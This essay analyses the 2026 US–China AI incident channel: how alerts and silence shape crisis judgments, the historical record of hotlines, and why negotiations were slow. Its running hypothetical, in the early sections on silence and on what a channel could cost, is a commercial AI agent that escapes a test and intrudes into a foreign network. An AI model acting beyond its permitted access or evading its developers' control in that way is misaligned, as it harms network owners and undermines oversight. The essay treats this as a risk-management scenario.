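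A government may stay silent for innocent reasons. The American government may not know about the accident because a company has not reported it, or lawyers may still be clearing the message. India did not use its hotline to warn Pakistan during the accidental launch in 2022, according to reports cited in *Call me, maybe*. Pakistan held back, but its leaders could reasonably have wondered why India was not calling.

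If officials know that companies are slow to report accidents, they will infer less from silence, but calls will also be less useful. Suppose Washington manages to call after only half of all accidents. The probability of an attack after silence falls to 58 per cent, but the probability after a call rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent.

It would be better not to have to interpret silence. China could send a question first when it detects the intrusion, and the United States could reply within minutes that it had found no record of such an operation and was still checking. Although the reply would prove little by itself, Chinese officials would know that Americans were awake and looking into the problem, and the company would have time to find its missing agent.

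### What a channel could cost

Elmgren and Koh count a voluntary channel among the cheapest ways for either government to manage AI risk. That is probably true in terms of money and staff. The more serious concerns are what a government might give away, neglect or come to depend on.

Blumenthal's fear of theft applies most to a dialogue in which engineers explain how their models work. An incident message can be much narrower, and Elmgren and Koh would exclude intelligence exchange altogether. If the American agent is already in a Chinese network, the network's owner has logs of what it did, and confirming the addresses it used reveals little more. The risk is greater when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion, because the alert then exposes a weakness and shows how well the sender can detect intrusions. A dishonest government could also send a false alert to see which systems the other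 rushed to check.

China has similar worries. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua, whom Freeman and McFarland quote, argues that Beijing puts building its retaliatory capability ahead of reassurance and keeps a high level of secrecy. A weaker military power has more to lose from revealing its gaps, so the two sides may face unequal risks even if they use the same forms. Officials could reduce these risks by sending only what the other side needs to stop the damage.

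Another objection is that leaders may announce a channel instead of doing something harder. After US defence secretary Pete Hegseth promised new military channels with China in November 2025, Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual with little practical effect. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the PLA's National Defence University write that early proposals for such agreements had more to do with self-image and international opinion, and that the measures cannot resolve the deeper conflict between the two countries. Presidents who can point to an AI hotline might feel less pressure to restrain dangerous testing.

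History gives some reason to doubt that a hotline displaces other agreements. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement in June 1963 and a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. That is only one case, and both governments were still frightened by the Cuban crisis. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel without announcing any red lines, but there is no sign that they could have agreed on red lines and gave them up for the channel. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* treats a simple hotline as far too little, though not a mistake, and recommends standing working groups and agreed manuals for managing crises.

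Either side can also show displeasure by withdrawing a channel that people rely on. In 2023 Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused China of closing and reopening communications to show displeasure or approval, according to an Associated Press report carried by Setopati, a Nepalese news site. Stokes and Cooper cite the Australian analyst John Garnaut, who says China twice cut the Defense Telephone Link for long periods in protest.

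Elmgren and Koh argue that neither side has leverage if both want the channel about equally. That may be true when the governments sign the agreement, but it is unlikely to be true during an incident. The government whose AI agent has escaped needs to explain itself and get the other's help, so it would concede more to keep the channel open.

Freeman and McFarland respond by proposing to keep some contacts too quiet to be worth cutting. American and Chinese officials began regular talks in the 1950s, when neither government recognised the other, and continued them until Henry Kissinger visited China in 1971. The talks may often have been shouting matches, but Freeman and McFarland report that they helped reduce the risk of war at several points. The AI channel is already too prominent for this protection because two presidents announced it at a summit. But a list of the two technical teams'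 telephone numbers might remain usable if the official line were suspended.

### The Chinese "seatbelts for speeders" argument

Many Chinese officials and scholars object that crisis links make the United States more willing to take risks near China, just as a seatbelt might make a driver go faster. In 2021 the Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, Tan Kefei, said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it kept increasing its forces in the region (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). Zhou Bo, a PLA senior colonel who has praised the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, complains in an essay quoted by Asia Times that Americans want China to "ensure their so-called 'security'" while they challenge it.

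According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), Chinese leaders saw the hotline as a way for Washington to talk its way out of the consequences of a provocation. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thinks they fear that an effective hotline would encourage close surveillance flights in particular. Hu Bo of Peking University connects the argument to the balance of power, arguing that a stronger navy gains more freedom to act if it can limit the danger of each encounter.

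A hotline could in principle increase the total danger by encouraging the American navy to patrol more. If it made each patrol a third less dangerous, the total danger would fall only if the number of patrols rose by less than half. If the number doubled, the total danger would rise by a third. Nobody appears to have measured whether American commanders change their plans because a hotline exists, and many other factors affect where they sail.

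Stokes and Cooper apply the same argument to China. They draw on Thomas Schelling, the American strategist who first proposed a direct US–Soviet link. Schelling described how governments deter each other with a "threat that leaves something to chance", the risk that a confrontation will get out of control. If a hotline reduces that risk, China might push harder against its weaker neighbours, confident that it could stop a clash with the United States from escalating. Stokes and Cooper therefore want the United States to favour mechanisms that restrain Beijing, and perhaps to insist on arrangements that include those neighbours.

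Each side thus fears that a hotline would embolden the other. With AI, this objection is strongest when a government chooses to send an autonomous system close to its rival. American commanders might use a less reliable drone near the Chinese coast if they knew they could call their Chinese counterparts after a malfunction. A joint rule on how close such systems may come, along the lines of the 1972 agreement, would address this risk better than a hotline.

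The argument that a channel encourages carelessness is much weaker for a commercial agent that escapes from a test. A hotline between two governments gives a company little reason to test less carefully, since the company would still face lawsuits, repair costs and angry customers. Even Hu Bo has proposed a hotline between American and Chinese theatre commanders.

### Research on whether hotlines work

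The evidence on hotlines is poor, and the people who have studied it most closely tend to be the most cautious. The Founders Pledge review found a clear theory of how hotlines could help but little empirical evidence that they do. It even left open whether they reduce or increase the risk of escalation.

A hotline's effect is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a crisis without it. Two governments whose relations are improving may be more likely both to install a line and to settle their disputes peacefully, so the line could get credit for peace that the better relations produced. A similar problem affects research on meetings between leaders. *Summit Meetings* (2021), a quantitative study, raises questions about whether summits manage conflict at all.

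The records are also selective. The United States and Russia have never published an official list of hotline uses, and Miller (2024) notes that public information about the line's role is uneven. The table lists what is known about several cases involving the Washington–Moscow line.

| Case | What the record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Both leaders used the line repeatedly, mostly to manage the crisis | Whether they would have clashed without it |
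| Carter and Brezhnev, 1977–80 | The exchanges became hostile, and one account was false | How the line would have worked in a nuclear crisis |
| Able Archer exercise, 1983 | Moscow feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack, and no known message passed over the line | Whether a call would have calmed anyone |
| Stray Soviet missile, 1984 | Moscow reportedly used the line to explain a mistaken launch | How much the explanation mattered, as there is little evidence |

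The 1967 war is the best-documented case, because both governments' messages are now public. *Call me, maybe* classifies 18 of the 21 messages (85.7 per cent) as crisis management, one (4.8 per cent) as a threat and two (9.5 per cent) as mixed or unclear. The coding shows what the leaders were trying to do, not what effect the messages had. A threat might also have been useful if it told the other side which action would provoke a response.

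Simon and Simon's study of the Carter years covers six hotline exchanges, all of which Carter began. None concerned a crisis likely to lead to nuclear war. In March 1977 Carter used the line for arms control talks, and Soviet officials privately asked him not to use it for such matters again. Later messages grew angrier, and in December 1980, after Carter had lost the election, Brezhnev did not answer. Simon and Simon conclude that the line loses its power to calm a dispute when leaders use it outside emergencies, though they warn against drawing too much from a single case.

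This appears to conflict with the advice to keep an AI channel in regular use. The two are compatible if routine messages pass between duty officers and engineers, while leaders keep their own line for emergencies. A monthly summary exchanged between engineers is unlikely to cause the alarm that one from a president might.

One of Carter's messages also failed because it left out the reassurance he wanted to give. When China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, shortly after Deng Xiaoping had visited the United States, Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that Washington had not been involved. The final text never said so and instead lectured Brezhnev about restraint. Brezhnev asked in his reply whether the timing was "a simple coincidence".

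Simon and Simon take a more favourable view in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*. They argue that the hotline lets leaders trust each other temporarily, provided they use it privately, reserve it for themselves and agree that they are in a crisis. *Call me, maybe* objects that Simon and Simon seem to have chosen cases in which leaders cooperated, and such cases cannot show how often the hotline fails.

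Formal models help explain what a hotline might do but cannot measure its effect. Schelling showed that rivals who cannot talk struggle to find a point where both will stop fighting, because each has to guess what the other would accept. Direct messages let them agree on a stopping point.

The Founders Pledge review also estimates the value of a hotline that could survive the start of a nuclear war. It assumes a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year and a 20 per cent chance that a limited war, killing 1 million people, grows into one that kills 1 billion. If the hotline lowered that 20 per cent to 19.98, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. This is a good argument for taking small effects seriously. But the review could not rule out a harmful effect, and if the hotline raised the figure to 20.02 per cent, about 2,000 more people would die each year on average.

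Crisis simulations could reduce this uncertainty. The review's researchers knew of no wargame that had tested what difference a hotline makes. A wargame about an AI crisis could present many pairs of teams with the same ambiguous intrusion and give a hotline to a randomly chosen half of the pairs. In some games the intrusion would be an attack, and the attackers would be allowed to lie when they called. In others it would be an accident, and some of the teams responsible would learn of it too late to call. The organisers could then count how often teams retaliated against an accident and how often they believed an attacker.

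Players do not put their own cities at risk, and American students may not make the decisions Chinese generals would. Even so, the comparison would show whether silence causes as much trouble as the calculation suggests, and whether a quick "we are checking" is enough to prevent it. It would cost little to run before the two governments settle their rules.

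## Why governments were slow to set one up

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and China took 34 months to agree on an AI incident channel after first agreeing at Woodside to discuss AI risks, and there is still no public sign that the channel is operational. The delay has at least seven plausible explanations. The table shows when talks should have progressed if each had been the main cause.

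| Explanation | Talks should advance when | Talks should stall when |
|---|---|---|
| General mistrust | Relations become more trusting | Either government accuses the other of something serious |
| Chip export controls and trade | Washington loosens the controls or the two sides settle a trade dispute | Washington tightens the controls |
| Beijing's habit of suspending contacts | Beijing has no fresh grievance | Washington offends Beijing, for example over Taiwan |
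| Indifference in the second Trump administration | The administration changes its mind | Trump takes office |
| No agency able to run a channel | A government creates one or gives an existing one more power | Leaders have agreed and officials have to carry it out |
| Weak domestic incident reporting | Reporting laws take effect | Officials have to promise alerts that companies need not supply |
| No event that alarmed both sides | Something frightens both governments at once | Only one government is worried |

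This is a weak test, because the two governments made only a few decisions about AI in those months and several causes could fit the same date. But it can show that some explanations don't account for particular delays.

### Mistrust and suspended contacts

Mistrust between the United States and China does not seem to have been the main obstacle. It was high throughout, so it cannot explain why talks stopped in one year and resumed in another, and the two governments still reached an agreement in September 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that hackers linked to the Chinese state were still inside American critical infrastructure at the time of the May summit. In December 2025, the administration had paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions that may have exposed nearly every American's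 phone data. In the month of the agreement, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

Mutual suspicion probably explains why the agreement says so little. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which reports his remarks, also describes an American suspicion that Beijing might seek concessions by stressing that it is behind in AI. Many in Washington now think it used the same tactic when it joined the World Trade Organization. Negotiators with these fears can most easily accept a text that commits them to very little.

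Beijing's habit of suspending contacts may have contributed to the first long gap. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This may have made a second round on AI harder to arrange, though the two presidents still agreed on their nuclear statement in Lima that November.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China seemed to treat the AI dialogue rather like earlier climate talks, partly as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, while the Americans saw it more as a way to manage risk. Talks that serve as a cooperation pillar are easy to cancel when relations are bad. But there is no public record of Beijing suspending the AI talks, and by 2025 there was no AI dialogue to suspend. Beijing's habit of suspending talks therefore looks more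 like a threat to a working channel than a cause of the delay in agreeing to one.

### Sullivan's account of the handover

Sullivan says that during the transition he told the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue. He attributes the gap after January 2025 to the new administration's view, which he called "just far more laissez-faire", and says its officials did not seem particularly interested. By May 2026, he said, that had "all changed in the past few weeks".

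The dates fit fairly well with the view that Washington was the reluctant party. Xi Jinping named AI as a subject for cooperation at Busan in October 2025, according to the Chinese account, but no talks followed. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Mehta said they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

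Sullivan's account reflects well on his own administration, so he is not a neutral witness. The trade war may also have left officials on both sides little time for AI in 2025. The second Trump administration's indifference cannot explain why no second round took place in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure, when Sullivan was still in office.

Sullivan attributes the delay during that period to Beijing. He believes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in principle that the two countries had to cooperate, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

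Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was also in Geneva, doubts that Chinese officials were as unaware of the risks as they claimed, noting that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegation may have understood the danger but still thought it more useful to discuss chips.

### Chinese explanations

No Chinese official of Sullivan's rank appears to have given a public account of the gap, so the American version is much better documented. Chinese scholars and commentators have offered partial explanations, mostly of why the talks resumed.

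Fudan University's assessment of the May summit emphasises that the trade teams that took over AI had met often enough to become a relatively stable channel between the two governments. On this account, AI talks had previously lacked a regular venue. The explanation is sensible but incomplete. The trade teams had been meeting since the spring of 2025 but did not hold their first AI dialogue until September 2026, so someone also had to want AI on the agenda.

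Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai on 17 July. American officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May, so the partnerships cannot have prompted Washington's interest. A more general fear of losing the lead is harder to rule out, although the new model that officials were talking about in May was American.

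China and the United States may also have disagreed about scope. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a foreign journalist told Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun in September that China had favoured a broad, multilateral approach and the United States a narrow one limited to safety and alerts, and that the new channel looked more like the American idea. Guo restated China's support for the United Nations and did not say whether Beijing had changed its position. If Beijing had held out for something broader, that would help to explain the slow start, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

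### An event that alarmed both governments

Of the possible reasons for the restart, concern about Anthropic's Mythos model fits the timing best. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm about the model had prompted quiet discussions before the May summit about reviving talks on an emergency channel. A meeting with the heads of large American banks about the banks' weaknesses reportedly shook Treasury Secretary Bessent, who then argued inside the administration for government reviews of new models. This may partly explain why a Treasury secretary came to lead the talks.

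Sullivan thought Beijing's urgency had risen too, but the two governments may not have feared the same thing. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some leading Chinese developers doubted they would ever catch up. Someone in that position might want talks in order to slow the Americans down or get access to their model, and care much less about a hotline for accidents.

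The need for a shared alarm is also only part of the explanation, because the presidents agreed to talks at Woodside in 2023 without an event like Mythos. In 2026 an alarming event seems to have made Washington willing, but the timing of the summit determined when this led to a text.

### Chips and trade

If export controls had determined the pace, AI talks should have followed American chip policy. They mostly did not.

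| Date | Chip controls | What happened on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Tightened | The presidents agreed to hold talks a month later |
| January 2026 | Loosened | No talks were announced until the May summit |
| End of May 2026 | Tightened | Talks and an agreement followed in September |
| November 2026 | Tightened | The presidents met three days later, but neither side announced an AI session |

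The January change let the Commerce Department consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The May guidance covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It was aimed at future shipments, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, since data centres already running the chips could keep using them. Beijing agreed to the incident channel less than four months later, while these restrictions were in place.

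Chips took up much of the conversation in Geneva, which may be one reason there was no second round. By 2026, the two governments seem to have found ways to keep chips out of the talks.

The most direct way was to leave export controls off the agenda. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that the September talks had excluded controls on both AI chips and the equipment for making them, which Stanciuc calls the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Beijing may have accepted this because it wanted relief from the controls less than before. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says chips were notably absent from the May summit partly for this reason, as China was moving faster towards making its own. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s, AsiaOne reported. He has an interest in making the controls look painless,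 but his account agrees with MLex's.

Officials also took care to answer questions about the two subjects separately. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Three days before the presidents met, a journalist asked Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. Mao criticised "closed and exclusive" groups, then said the two sides were staying in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). She did not make the meeting conditional on any change to the agreement.

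A crisis channel is easier to separate from the dispute over chips, because a government can promise to report a runaway model without agreeing to buy or sell chips. Separating the wider dialogue from that dispute will be harder. MacCarthy and Schonander list chip controls and Chinese access to American models among the questions it has to settle, and Fudan's assessment predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls.

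AI safety can still be tied to trade even when it is kept separate from chips. The September summit produced the incident channel along with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and, Wu reports, a two-month extension of the trade truce. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Beijing would have agreed to the channel without the trade measures.

### Agreeing to a channel and operating one

Stanciuc reported on 21 September that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the American proposal for alerts. Five days later the Chinese government published its agreement to a channel. Once both governments were willing, they evidently needed little time to agree on a single sentence, but it gave officials very little guidance for building the channel.

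The 1963 agreement between Washington and Moscow was different. It had an annex that specified the telegraph circuits, their route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the teleprinters each side would supply. The line opened ten weeks after the signing. By 6 December 2026 slightly more than ten weeks had passed since the US–China summit, and the public record on the AI channel looked like this:

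| Detail | What officials have published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Nothing on the channel; the Treasury and China's trade officials lead the talks | An agency on each side |
| Contacts | Nothing | Posts, deputies and hours of duty |
| Trigger | Bessent's references to serious incidents and national security | An agreed definition, and examples |
| Equipment | Nothing | Whether messages go by voice or text, and over what system |
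| Response time | Bessent's statement that warnings should be prompt | A time limit for sending, acknowledging or answering |
| Testing | Nothing | A first test, and a schedule for later ones |
| After an alert | Nothing | Who asks questions, who acts and when an incident closes |

Nearly everything in the middle column comes from American officials. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not include the working topics Bessent listed, so the two governments may not agree even on his general description.

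Some of these gaps are normal, since governments have good reasons not to publish telephone numbers or encryption details. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the rest. The two defence ministries published their rules for requesting a crisis call, which would not help an attacker. If officials had agreed on a trigger and a response time for AI, they could probably say so.

The lack of suitable agencies therefore explains the present delay better than it explains the earlier ones. Neither government had a much more capable agency in September 2026 than in 2025, yet the presidents agreed anyway. The public record does not yet show a working channel, however, and the lack of agencies becomes a problem when someone has to answer the line. Asia Society argues that fragmented bureaucracies can waste even moments of political will, and that without agencies able to set thresholds and follow through,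 leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

Weak incident reporting is a similar obstacle. No AI talks followed when China's stricter deadlines for cyber incidents took effect in November 2025, or when California's reporting law took effect in January 2026. The presidents did not wait for better reporting in September, but their officials may need it before they can promise prompt alerts.

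The lack of agreed definitions could also slow the work. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Officials could then begin working together before agreeing on what should trigger a call, but duty officers would still not know when to make one.

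### The November chip rule and the Miami summit

The November rule made it harder to keep chips separate from AI safety than anything else since the agreement. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, explains that Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule, which took effect on the day Trump left for Asia, requires data centres abroad that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify the end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

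The Commerce Department issued the remote access rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the AI talks. So although the two governments have separated the subjects, the same people handle both, at least on the American side. This could be useful, because Treasury Secretary Bessent can judge how much pressure the talks will bear. But it also means that Chinese officials who are angry about the rule will have to negotiate with one of its authors.

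China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The presidents still met two days later, and neither government has announced a suspension of work on the channel. When Beijing suspends contacts to show displeasure, it normally says so publicly, as it did in 2022, because a suspension that nobody notices wouldn't convey that displeasure. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that Beijing quietly put off the November session because of the rule.

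Preparations for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December may also be slowing the work. The two-month extension moved the end of the truce from 10 November to early January. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the fate of the truce both appear to be left for Miami, and does not list the incident channel as unfinished business. The trade teams responsible for the AI talks therefore have a more urgent deadline. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also see the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the détente.

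Events in Miami could help show which of the remaining explanations is right. If the presidents finish the tariff deal and officials still cannot name a host for the channel by the spring, a shortage of capable agencies will look like a better explanation than trade. If Beijing postpones the AI dialogue and cites the chip rule, that would show the two subjects were more closely linked than Greer and Bessent suggested.
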